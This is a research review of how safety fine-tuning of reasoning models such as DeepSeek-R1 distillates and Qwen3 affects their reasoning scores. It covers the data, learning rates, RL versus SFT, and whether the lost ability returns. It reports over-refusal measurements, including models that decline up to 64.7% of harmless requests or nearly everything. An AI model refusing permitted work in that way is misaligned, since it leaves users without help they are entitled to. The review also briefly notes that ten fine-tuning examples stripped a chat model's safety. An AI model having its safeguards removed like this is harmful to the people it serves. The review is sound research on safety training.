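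The table shows how many points each method lost in reasoning and gained in safety. The safety gain is the change in the mean of eight scores. The gains below use the individual scores because the printed average for the 14B model before training is 65.8, but its eight scores average 60.8.

| Method | 7B: reasoning lost | 7B: safety gained | 14B: reasoning lost | 14B: safety gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
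| SFT (short) | 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| TARS | 2.0 | 29.0 | 0.8 | 23.6 |
| PPO | 3.4 | 39.5 | 1.1 | 15.1 |
| GRPO | 3.8 | 34.6 | 0.9 | 21.3 |
| STAR-1 | 4.0 | 38.7 | 4.7 | 26.3 |
| Alpha-Align | 5.6 | 23.7 | 9.0 | 14.3 |

The short SFT run hardly reduced the reasoning ability of the 7B and 14B models, but this is not an achievement, because it hardly made them safer either. It worked much better on the 1.5B model, where the safety score rose from 31.0 to 72.5 and reasoning fell by only half a point. SafeChain also improved safety only slightly. In a separate test on the 7B model, it produced safe responses 59.3% of the time on average, compared with 51.7% for the model without safety training and 94.3% for STAR-1.

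But a larger gain in safety did not always come with a larger loss in reasoning. TARS raised the 14B model's safety by 23.6 points and lowered its reasoning by less than one point. Alpha-Align raised safety by less and lowered reasoning by 9.0 points. Much of that loss came from MMLU, which fell from 67.65% to 51.05%, but the average over the other four benchmarks also fell by about 7 points.

In this comparison, all four RL methods lowered the 7B model's average score, by between 2.0 and 5.6 points, whereas *Beyond SFT* had found no loss of ability after safety training with RL. Using RL for safety training therefore does not by itself prevent a loss.

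STAR-1 lowered the average score more here than in the original paper, by 4.0 points instead of 3.0 in the 7B model and by 4.7 instead of 1.4 in the 14B model. This may be because the two groups used partly different benchmarks, and because researchers who propose a new method have less reason to find the best settings for older ones. Both groups found a clear loss on HumanEval. Wang and colleagues reported a loss of 5.5 points in both models, while Sun and colleagues reported 6.1 points in the 7B model and 8.5 in the 14B model. Because separate evaluations agree on this loss, it is more credible than the small changes in the averages.

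Over-refusal varied even more than reasoning. Sun and colleagues measured how often the 7B model declined harmless requests in three test sets. The average refusal rate was 4.7% before safety training, 2.0% after SafeChain, 35.0% after STAR-1 and 64.7% after RealSafe-R1. Of the three training datasets, only SafeChain includes harmless requests.

### Why the losses differ so much

Three of the 2025 studies trained the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and tested it on GPQA. Comparing them removes the starting model as an explanation.

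| Safety data | Chain of thought in the data | Learning rate | Passes | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | One fixed sentence | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 55.6 | 40.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 harmful requests | Long | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| STAR-1 | Long | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| RealSafe-R1 | Long | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 61.5 | 61.5 |

Training on the three datasets with long chains of thought kept the score about the same or raised it, even at the highest learning rate. Only DirectRefusal caused a large loss. For this model, the form of the responses, or something that changed along with it, mattered more than the strength of the training, which was not enough on its own to cause severe damage.

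DirectRefusal and SafeChain differ in the length of the chain of thought, but also in the harmful requests and the source of the responses. Jiang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of length. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model, answer SafeChain's 40,000 requests without a long chain of thought, and trained the 7B and 8B models on its answers. LiveCodeBench fell from 39.3% to 14.5% in the 7B model and from 40.4% to 17.4% in the 8B model, whereas training on SafeChain had left both scores unchanged. MATH-500 fell by 4.0 and 16.6 points, respectively.

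More than half of the 40,000 requests were harmless, so refusals alone did not cause these losses. Most of the training examples taught the models to answer directly where they would previously have reasoned first. Scores on HumanEval, whose tasks are much easier than those in LiveCodeBench, rose almost as much after training on the GPT-3.5 answers as after training on SafeChain. This pattern would make sense if the models had stopped reasoning at length, since only the hard tasks require long reasoning. But the GPT-3.5 answers also came from a different model, with its own vocabulary and style, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the missing chain of thought from that of the change of model.

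Wang and colleagues removed the chains of thought from STAR-1 and kept the requests, final answers and training settings the same. Without the chains of thought, the average share of safe responses fell from 93.3% to 79.2% in the 7B model and from 90.3% to 54.1% in the 1.5B model. They published only safety scores for these models, so the effect of this change on reasoning is unknown.

The safety result is surprising because short refusals were more effective in *Safety Tax*. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high and replaced the chain of thought with a sentence stating the decision to refuse. A model trained on STAR-1 without chains of thought gets no example of what to write in its chain of thought, and may still reason towards a harmful answer.

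The size of the loss also depends on the starting model. *Safety Tax* provides a controlled comparison of this effect because Huang and colleagues applied the same data and settings to all three models. Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered GPQA scores by 7.1 points for s1.1-32B, 8.1 for LIMO-32B and 1.0 for the DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost less because a related model wrote the SafeChain responses, so the training text resembled the DeepSeek model's own output.

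Another possible explanation is the amount of earlier reasoning training. The DeepSeek model had learned from 800,000 examples, s1.1-32B from about 1,000 and LIMO-32B from 817. For the last two, the safety stage contained about as many examples as the reasoning stage, and a habit learned from so few examples may be easy to overwrite. But if that were the whole explanation, the DeepSeek model should also have withstood DirectRefusal, and it lost 15.2 points, slightly more than LIMO-32B. The similarity of the text fits both results better, although three models are too few to establish either explanation.

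The models may also differ in origin. Huang and colleagues treat the Qwen chat model as the starting point of all three, while Jiang and colleagues list the DeepSeek model as coming from the base version of Qwen, before any chat training. Origin also complicates comparisons across model sizes. DeepSeek built its 1.5B and 7B models from Qwen models specialised in mathematics, the 8B model from Meta's Llama, and the 14B model from a general Qwen model. STAR-1 reduced performance most in the 7B model and not at all in the 32B model, but the models' origins could explain this as easily as their sizes.

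None of the four studies from 2025 varied the learning rate alone. The learning rate probably matters, because near a minimum of the reasoning loss, moving the weights five times as far in the same direction raises that loss about 25 times as much. Huang and colleagues used five times the learning rate of Wang and colleagues, with the same number of examples and passes, and found larger losses of reasoning ability. But the training text also differed, as did the models in the case of s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the learning rate.

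When Wang and colleagues varied only the amount of data, it had a small effect. Training on all 40,000 SafeChain examples instead of a random 1,000 lowered the reasoning average by a further 1.3 points in the 1.5B model and 0.9 in the 7B model. Choosing higher-quality STAR-1 examples also had little effect on reasoning, but it improved safety. Compared with training on 1,000 lower-quality examples, training on the best 1,000 raised the reasoning score by 1.4 points in the 1.5B model and lowered it by 0.3 in the 7B model, while safety improved by 14 and 9 points, respectively.

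Wang and colleagues also added as many as 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones in STAR-1, each paired with a helpful answer. Across two models, the share of harmless XSTest questions that the models answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, and the average reasoning score rose from 56.3 to 57.2. Safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. The reasoning gain is too small to be sure it is real, but it is consistent with the idea that models lose less reasoning ability when the safety data includes some examples of reasoning toward a useful answer.

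The controlled comparisons explain only part of the range. Changing only the starting model shifted the loss on GPQA by about 7 points with SafeChain and about 9 with DirectRefusal. Changing the quantity or quality of the data shifted the average by about one point. The largest differences, 14 to 25 points, appeared when researchers replaced long reasoned responses with short ones and changed the author of the text at the same time.

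### Reasoning learned by imitation

Every model in these experiments learned its long reasoning through SFT on worked solutions. This includes the models in Sun and colleagues' comparison that were trained with RL, because they used RL only in the safety stage.

Safety fine-tuning could affect reasoning learned through RL more or less than it affects distilled reasoning. Zhu and colleagues found that RL changes fewer of a model's weights than SFT does, and later training might easily undo such small changes. But they might also mean that RL mainly strengthens abilities already present after pretraining, which could be harder to remove.

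The DeepSeek 32B model's small loss after SafeChain training is particularly weak evidence about models trained with RL. Both the 32B model and the 70B model that wrote the SafeChain responses had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the safety data was unusually close to the 32B model's own style. A model trained with RL develops its own way of reasoning, which another model's text may not match. If this similarity limited the loss, the same dataset could do more damage to an RL-trained model.

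## Experiments on models trained by reinforcement learning themselves

Few experiments start from a model that itself learned the ability at risk through RL. Five come closest, and in three of them the later training was for safety. Sun and colleagues applied their method, SAVeR², to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* introduces a safety-trained version of the same model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a small model that its developers trained for safety with RL.

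The later training in the other two had nothing to do with safety. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues trained a model on mathematics by RL and then fine-tuned it on programming. In *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal documents.

| Starting model | Source of the ability | Later training | Safety training? | Result |
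|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (SAVeR²) | SFT and RL | Short SFT, then RL that included reasoning problems | Yes | MMLU 86.6 → 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (R1-Safe) | SFT and RL | SFT, then RL | Yes | Reportedly within 1% |
| Qwen3-4B | RL or distillation (sources differ) | RL on harmful requests | Yes | AIME 65.6 → 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B after RL | RL | SFT on programming | No | MATH-500 73.0 → 42.3 |
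| Qwen3-8B | RL or distillation (sources differ) | SFT on documents | No | Instruction following 85 → 45 |

Both large losses followed SFT on subjects other than safety. None of the safety experiments used SFT alone, so none tested the most common form of safety fine-tuning.

### Safety training of the full DeepSeek-R1

Sun and colleagues first trained R1 with SFT on 100 examples of reasoned refusals. They then ran 500 steps of RL on 15,000 examples, which included harmful requests, harmless requests, and problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The KL penalty was ten times as strong as in their runs on smaller models, which should have kept R1 closer to its starting point.

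They measured safety with Beyond Safe Answer, a benchmark that scores the chain of thought separately from the final answer. The share of R1's final answers that were safe rose from 94.63% to 98.80%. The share of its chains of thought that handled the risk correctly rose far more, from 37.98% to 72.99%.

The model's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell 1.34 points, from 86.63% to 85.29%. If Sun and colleagues used the full test of about 14,000 questions, the model got nearly 190 more wrong, which is probably too many to be chance. But MMLU is a weak test of what RL taught R1, because many of its questions are about facts that a model learns in pretraining and can recall without a long chain of thought.

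Sun and colleagues report no mathematics or programming scores for the 671B model, so their claim to have preserved its reasoning rests on MMLU, where its score fell slightly. Their results for distilled models show that MMLU can be a misleading measure of reasoning. After SAVeR² training, the 7B model gained 1.8 points on MMLU but lost 6.0 points on LiveCodeBench, or ten problems out of 166. The 14B model lost 3.1 points on MMLU but improved slightly on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

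To make DeepSeek-R1-Safe, Zhejiang University and Huawei wrote a set of safety examples in Chinese and English, with chains of thought and safe answers. They used supervised safety training first, then RL. Their definition of safety includes Chinese legal requirements as well as refusing to help with crime or violence. They say the model kept its reasoning performance, but give no figures in their description of it. Detailed scores would have made it more informative about SFT.

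The figures come from press coverage. Jackson (2025) reports in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* that the model scored within 1% of R1 on tests of knowledge, mathematical reasoning and counterfactual text generation. The AI Track's *Huawei and Zhejiang University Launch DeepSeek-R1-Safe at Huawei Connect 2025* lists the tests as MMLU, GSM8K and C-Eval. GSM8K consists of school word problems about as hard as the juggler problem, and C-Eval is a multiple-choice exam in Chinese. A strong model can do well on all three without long reasoning.

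The coverage appears to rest on Huawei's own announcement. The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring* attributes its account to a post on the company's WeChat page. Even if the 1% figure is right, it describes the model after both SFT and RL, so it can't show whether SFT damaged R1's reasoning and RL then repaired it.

### Safety training by RL in a small model

Qwen3-4B can write a long chain of thought before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly (non-thinking mode). Its developers trained it with RL on about 20,000 samples, two thirds of them in thinking mode. Every prompt was a harmful request, so unlike SAVeR², this training included no reasoning problems that might have helped preserve the model's mathematical ability.

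The developers compared two rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if a safety classifier rated both the chain of thought and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward added a score for helpfulness and penalised refusals. A safe answer with a helpfulness score of 3 received a hybrid reward of 3, while a refusal received at most −5 and an unsafe answer at most −10.

The table gives the results in thinking mode, in percent. A classifier that played no part in the training judged safety and refusals.

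| Model | Safe | Refused | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.0 | 6.5 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| After guard-only RL | 100.0 | 95.2 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| After hybrid RL | 97.4 | 6.2 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only model refused nearly everything in the safety test and still did as well on AIME as before, whereas SFT on DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's reasoning score by 31 points. So a model can learn to refuse without losing its ability to reason at length. The difference may be that RL let Qwen3-4B write its own chain of thought before refusing, while DirectRefusal supplied a single fixed sentence. But the two experiments also used different models and data, so comparing them cannot isolate this cause.

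The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* concludes that the hybrid model "retains high general capability". That is fair as a broad description, but all three reasoning scores fell in thinking mode, by an average of 2.6 points. The largest drop, 4.7 points on GPQA, is about nine questions if the developers used the 198-question Diamond subset. In non-thinking mode, the average over the same three tests fell by 0.2 points. This pattern would be expected if the training disturbed long reasoning in particular, but the developers report one result for each reward, and chance could account for much of it.

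The hybrid reward is also unusual for safety training because it penalises refusals even when the request is harmful. The model therefore learned to give harmless answers to harmful requests and rarely declined them outright.

A bigger difficulty is that Qwen3-4B may not be an RL-trained reasoning model. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the small Qwen3 models learned from a larger one. They wrote their own answers, and training moved their token probabilities towards those of the larger model. This method, on-policy distillation, uses the model's own text, as RL does, but rewards agreement with a teacher instead of a correct result. Thinking Machines, however, describes Qwen3-8B as having learned to reason with RL.

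The same doubt applies to Sun and colleagues' test of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a related model. SAVeR² raised the model's share of safe responses to one set of jailbreak prompts from 84% to 100%, while the model's MATH-500 score fell from 95.4% to 95.0%, a difference of two problems.

### A large loss after training on code

Sabbaghi and colleagues provide the clearest case of a single model trained by RL and then by supervised fine-tuning. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 56.6% of MATH-500, and trained it by RL on competition problems until it solved 73.0%. They then fine-tuned it on 25,000 programming examples. Its score on a programming test, MBPP+, rose from 57.1% to 62.5%, but its MATH-500 score fell to 42.3%.

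The model lost 30.7 points, almost twice the 16.4 points that RL had added, so the programming data must have affected more than the improvement from RL. It may have weakened mathematical skills from earlier training, or changed how the model set out its solutions. Sabbaghi and colleagues did not report results for the same programming training on the model before RL, so the experiment cannot show whether RL had made the model's mathematical skills more fragile.

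They had already used LoRA as a precaution against forgetting. When they trained all the weights, MATH-500 accuracy also fell substantially. Niu and colleagues' test of a 600-million-parameter model on grammar, a much less demanding ability, gave a result in the same direction. But 25,000 examples is 25 times as many as Huang and colleagues used for refusals, and programming is closer to mathematics than refusing is, so a short safety stage could do much less damage.

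#### Making the RL solution more robust

Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that ordinary RL can leave a model in a state where a small later change in its behaviour greatly reduces its reward. Their remedy, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), changes the RL stage and requires no change to later fine-tuning. Ordinary RL maximises the current model's average reward, whereas FRPO maximises the lowest average reward among all models within an average KL divergence of ρ from the current one. ρ represents how far later training might move the model.

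Checking all those models one by one would be impossible, but the worst one has a simple form. It produces the same answers as the current model, with the probability of each answer multiplied by e^(−r/λ) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and λ controls how strongly the worst model favours bad answers. A larger ρ corresponds to a smaller λ. Substituting this form into the problem gives a quantity that RL can maximise directly:

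−λ log E[e^(−r/λ)]

E is the average over the model's own answers to a problem. FRPO averages the result over problems and subtracts the usual KL penalty. As λ grows, the expression approaches the ordinary average reward.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and a model solves each problem in half of its attempts. Its average reward is 0.5, but its FRPO value is about 0.44 when λ is 2 and 0.14 when λ is 0.2. Another model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its average reward and FRPO value are both 0.5 for any λ. The second model scores higher under FRPO because its results on each problem are more consistent.

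Fine-tuning that moves a model by a fixed KL divergence can do less harm to answers that the model almost always gets right. Reducing the success rate on a problem from 50% to 25% takes a KL divergence of at least 0.13, while an equal drop from 99% to 74% takes at least 0.63.

Sabbaghi and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with several values of λ and then gave every model the same programming data.

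| RL method | MATH-500 after RL | MATH-500 after programming SFT | MBPP+ after programming SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 4 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, λ = 1 | 73.0 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.2 | 73.4 | 59.3 | 61.7 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

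FRPO with λ = 2 reduced the loss in mathematics from 30.7 points to 8.5, or by about 72%, without extra computation. The model still finished above its level before RL, and it became just as good at programming.

According to the theory, the best λ is roughly the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ). The standard deviation was about 0.5, and the divergence per token in the other fine-tuning runs was mostly between 0.02 and 0.3. Using that range for ρ gives a λ between about 0.6 and 2.5, which includes the two best settings, 1 and 2. Results outside that range are uneven, with λ = 0.2 doing better than λ = 0.5. Each score averages three fine-tuning runs, but the variation between separate RL runs is unknown and could explain some of this unevenness.

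A group that downloads a finished reasoning model cannot use FRPO as a defence against the safety tax, because the method has to be applied during the RL stage. Sabbaghi and colleagues used it mainly for the reverse problem, keeping safety training intact during later fine-tuning. They did not test whether mathematical ability learned with FRPO survives training on refusals.

### Instruction following lost and restored

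Thinking Machines wanted Qwen3-8B to learn the contents of company documents and remain a good assistant, which the researchers measured with IF-eval, a test of instruction following. Training on documents alone raised the model's score on questions about the documents from 18% to 43% but lowered its IF-eval score from 85% to 45%.

When 30% of the training examples were chats with answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself, its IF-eval score fell less, from 85% to 79%, but it also learned less about the documents, scoring 36%. No mixture kept the IF-eval score at 85%. With LoRA, the model also learned less from the documents and still became worse at following instructions.

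The researchers then restored most of the lost behaviour by on-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and the fine-tuned model as the student. The student wrote answers to general chat prompts, and each token received the reward log(teacher's probability / student's probability). If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the reward was log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. After this training, IF-eval rose from 79% to 83%, and the score on the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

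Thinking Machines suggests that behaviour learned through RL is fragile because RL changes only small parts of the network. The experiment does not test that explanation, since it includes no model that learned to follow instructions without RL. It also did not measure performance on mathematics before and after the document training. The recovery does not show that the ability had survived in a hidden form, because the original model supplied a target for every token, and training on those targets could have instilled the ability again.

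### The missing matched comparison

No published experiment appears to compare RL and distillation under equal conditions. This would require training one base model to the same accuracy with each method, then giving both versions identical safety SFT. Existing results cannot replace such an experiment, because the 31-point loss in s1.1-32B and the 1.3-point loss in DeepSeek-R1 come from models of different sizes, trained for safety with different data and methods and tested on different benchmarks.

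Thinking Machines has already run something close to the first half of this experiment. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics by RL for about 70 steps, then used on-policy distillation to train a fresh copy of the base model to match the RL-trained one. The copy reached the same AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. Neither model received safety training.

A full comparison would need a third version, trained by SFT on correct solutions from the RL-trained version, because on-policy distillation is too similar to RL to represent models distilled by SFT. Using those solutions would also keep the style of reasoning similar across all three versions. The researchers could save several checkpoints of each version during training and select ones with matching scores on mathematics and programming.

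Researchers would then fine-tune every version on the same refusals, in the same order and with the same settings. A different model should write the refusals so that they don't resemble one version's text more than another's. Using both short refusals and long reasoned ones, in separate runs, would show whether the answer depends on the form of the data. The base model should receive the same training, to measure how much of any loss affects skills from pretraining. Training separate copies on harmless chat examples would help distinguish the effect of learning to refuse from the effect of further supervised fine-tuning in general.

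The main result would be the difference between how much the RL-trained and SFT-trained versions lose after safety fine-tuning. If the RL-trained version fell from 80% to 70% and the SFT-trained version from 80% to 76%, RL would have increased the loss by 6 points. In that case, experiments on distilled models would understate how much reasoning ability models such as R1 lose. The comparison should use raw changes in score. It should also cover several learning rates, because the same settings may make one version safer than the other, and a fair test compares reasoning at equal levels of safety.

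Even a 6-point difference would be hard to detect in a small study. At about 80% accuracy on MATH-500, a single score has a standard error of roughly 1.8 points. The difference between two drops in accuracy depends on four scores, so its standard error would be about 3.6 points if their errors were independent. Using the same problems throughout and averaging many answers to each would reduce the error. Researchers would also need to repeat both stages of training several times, because a single RL run might produce an unusually fragile or robust model.

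## Whether the ability is lost, unused or mismeasured

A reasoning score can fall after safety fine-tuning for three reasons. The model's weights may no longer support the ability. The model may still have the ability but not use it, because it refuses or answers too briefly. Or the test may measure the ability wrongly, by cutting off the model's answers or parsing them incorrectly. A few minutes of training may bring back an unused ability, but restoring a lost one could require repeating an expensive RL stage.

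### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Length of answers | Accuracy over many attempts | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | May stay long | Stays low | About as much as the ability first took to learn |
| Unused | Much shorter, or refusals | High if the model still reasons occasionally | A few steps |
| Mismeasured | Often unchanged, or close to the limit | Depends on the fault in the test | None |

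The usual measure of accuracy over many attempts is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For 64 attempts, that chance is 96% when p is 5%, but only 6% when p is 0.1%. Pass@k can therefore distinguish an ability that the model now rarely uses from one that has almost disappeared. It works badly on multiple-choice tests such as GPQA, because ten random guesses among four options will include the correct answer 94% of the time.

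The three explanations predict some of the same results. A model that refuses every problem has a pass@k of zero even if its mathematical ability is intact, and a model that can no longer check its work may also write less. Brief retraining is the most informative test, but researchers should give the same retraining to a model that never had the ability, as a control. If that model improves just as much, the retraining taught the ability rather than recovering it.

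### Noise and misread answers

AIME scores are noisy because the test has only 30 problems. If a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem of this kind, the standard error of its score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or about 8.9 percentage points. Any score between about 22% and 58% would be unsurprising.

Huang and colleagues found that s1.1-32B solved 12 problems before DirectRefusal training and 4 after it. That 27-point drop is large compared with its standard error, which is about 11 points if the two scores are independent. After SafeChain training the model solved 9 problems, a drop of three that is well within the noise.

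These standard errors reflect chance both in which problems the test contains and in how the model answers them, and repeated runs reduce only the second. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek's distilled 7B model on AIME 2024 ten times and found a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. Averaging ten such runs reduces the standard error from this source to about 2 points. They recommend at least ten runs for tests this small. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two five-run averages may differ on AIME 2025.

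Scores also depend on the hardware and software used for testing. The 7B model's AIME score varied by up to 6 points between computer clusters. Another model, s1.1-7B, scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another. If researchers take the "before" score from someone else's paper and measure the "after" score themselves, such differences could account for the whole safety tax.

Limits on answer length can look like forgetting more directly. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that answers close to their limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, and that lower limits reduced scores. For example, a model that would solve 80% of problems without a limit scores 72% if a tenth of its correct solutions are too long. If safety training lengthens its chains of thought so that a quarter of those solutions are too long, the score drops to 60%. A high enough limit would remove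 this 12-point drop. A limit can also hide a real loss, because a model that writes less after safety training exceeds the limit less often.

A testing program also has to find the final answer in the model's output. If it looks for the answer in a box and the safety-tuned model now writes it in a sentence, the program may mark a correct answer wrong. A program that compares text exactly may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend software that recognises equivalent expressions.

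Researchers could rule out most of these errors by reading a sample of the answers marked wrong and counting how many are refusals, how many are unfinished and how many are correct.

### Recovery of facts

Small controlled experiments support the idea that fine-tuning hides abilities without removing them. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that changed how the model used them, and a few steps of relevant training revived capabilities hidden this way.

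Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed a test of whether a model could recover what it had forgotten without being retaught it. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

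To see whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model for one pass on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the model could succeed only if it still held the facts. When they did this after the first 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy recovered to nearly 100%, and at the end of that training it still recovered to 96%. They call such a drop in accuracy spurious forgetting, and attribute it to a change in how the model applies its knowledge to a task.

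They also tested refusals. Ten examples that presented Llama-2-7B-Chat as an absolutely obedient agent lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals raised it to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence that an ability survived, because refusing is simple enough that ten examples might teach it from scratch.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case in which forgotten facts returned without retraining on them. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then on new biographies whose answers overlapped with those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new biographies alone, and then slowly and permanently declined.

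According to their analysis, the new training first moves the model's internal representations of all the old facts in one common direction, which favours answers like the new ones. Suppose the correct answer to an old question scores 5, a rival old answer scores 3 and the best answer of the new type scores 2. If the shift adds 4 to every answer of the new type, the best of them rises to 6 and the model wrongly chooses it. But the correct answer still scores higher than its old rival, and removing the shift restores it. Changes specific to each fact build up more slowly and cause the permanent loss. In a small transformer, subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse.

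The collapse occurred when the new answers were concentrated in one part of the vocabulary. DirectRefusal has a similar structure, since every chain of thought in it is the same sentence. If the same mechanism applies, much of the damage from a short run on such data would be reversible, and longer training would make more of it permanent. But Palit and colleagues studied only factual recall, which takes a few tokens. A long solution takes thousands, many of which can spoil it if they are wrong.

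### Recovery of reasoning

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tests whether long reasoning survives later training. It compares a "drilled" model, trained repeatedly on the same solutions, with a model trained on them once. Both then received further fine-tuning on either general instructions or answers without reasoning. After the answer-only training, the drilled model's median response was 103 tokens, compared with 1,294 for the other model.

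Forcing the drilled model to start a chain of thought was not enough to restore its performance, because it often stopped after a few lines or looped. Nudging it while it answered recovered 41% of its extra loss after instruction tuning, but only 6.5% after answer-only training. Twenty training updates on correct solutions to new problems closed 98% and 97% of the gap, respectively. The base model had written those solutions, so they contained nothing beyond its original ability. The researchers had planned to argue that the loss was more than a lost habit, but they dropped the claim because the recovery far exceeded the threshold they had set in advance.

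The result fits an unused ability better than a lost one, but users may not be able to restore it themselves. After answer-only training, neither method applied at the time of answering restored most of the reasoning, so the model would reason poorly if a developer released it without retraining it.

The models in that experiment learned from written solutions. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) is more relevant to abilities learned through RL. It reports that a round of SFT partway through a 1.5-billion-parameter model's RL training sharply reduced its reasoning ability, even when the SFT data were the model's own correct solutions. Further RL restored the ability.

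The proposed explanation treats reasoning as a tree in which a few steps connect large branches. In this account, SFT breaks some connections but leaves the branches intact, so RL only has to repair the connections. But the additional RL could instead have taught the ability again from scratch. Comparing the number of training steps needed for recovery with the number needed originally would help distinguish the two. The instruction following that Thinking Machines restored in Qwen3-8B could also have been relearned rather than recovered.

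Neither experiment used safety training, but *RAJ-PGA* (2025) did, and one of its results hints at an unused ability. SFT on direct refusals lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek's distilled 32B model from above 95% to about 60% on ARC, a collection of school science questions with an easy and a hard part. A loss of long reasoning cannot easily explain the drop on the easy questions, because most of them do not require it. Needless refusals, very brief answers or a changed answer format seem more likely causes, though accuracy alone cannot show which.

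No published study appears to have made a safety-tuned reasoning model reason at length or briefly retrained it on reasoning. The retraining test would be quick, since twenty updates on mathematics problems would probably not take much longer than the DirectRefusal training. The chat model that s1.1-32B came from could be the control.

If forcing a model to keep reasoning didn't help, that would prove little, because forcing can also lower the accuracy of ordinary reasoning models. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) tested a version of it on such models. Whenever a model finished early, the researchers cut off the ending and added a cue to continue, up to 20 times. The average length rose from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, but accuracy steadily declined because the extra text often replaced useful partial work.

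### Small changes to many layers

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the stored weights unchanged, including 86.0% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, while SFT left only 6–15% unchanged. The weights that RL changed lay in nearly every layer. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated one model's RL training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new version scored 72.2% on MATH-500, against 69.8% for the original RL-trained version, so this small share of the weights was enough to produce the improvement.

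Part of the contrast comes from rounding, as Zhu and colleagues also found. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in one RL run of a 30-billion-parameter model, only 0.54% of the weights stayed the same in the full-precision copy kept for training. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that few changes appear in the usual 16-bit format because it drops any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, so about 26 steps of 0.000003 must accumulate in the same direction before the 16-bit weight changes.

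The finding is still relevant despite rounding. Developers usually release the rounded weights, and the released model can reason, so the changes that remain after rounding must be enough for it to reason.

Later training might easily overwrite the small changes that RL makes, or it might easily avoid them. Ordinary SFT is unlikely to avoid all of them. If it changes 90% of all weights, regardless of which ones RL changed, it will also change about 90% of the weights that RL changed. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' comparisons, SFT on a model's own text changed only 8.8% of the weights, so by the same reasoning it would change about 9% of those that RL changed.

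The real overlap is probably larger, because different training runs tend to change the same weights. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues found a similar excess among five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms.

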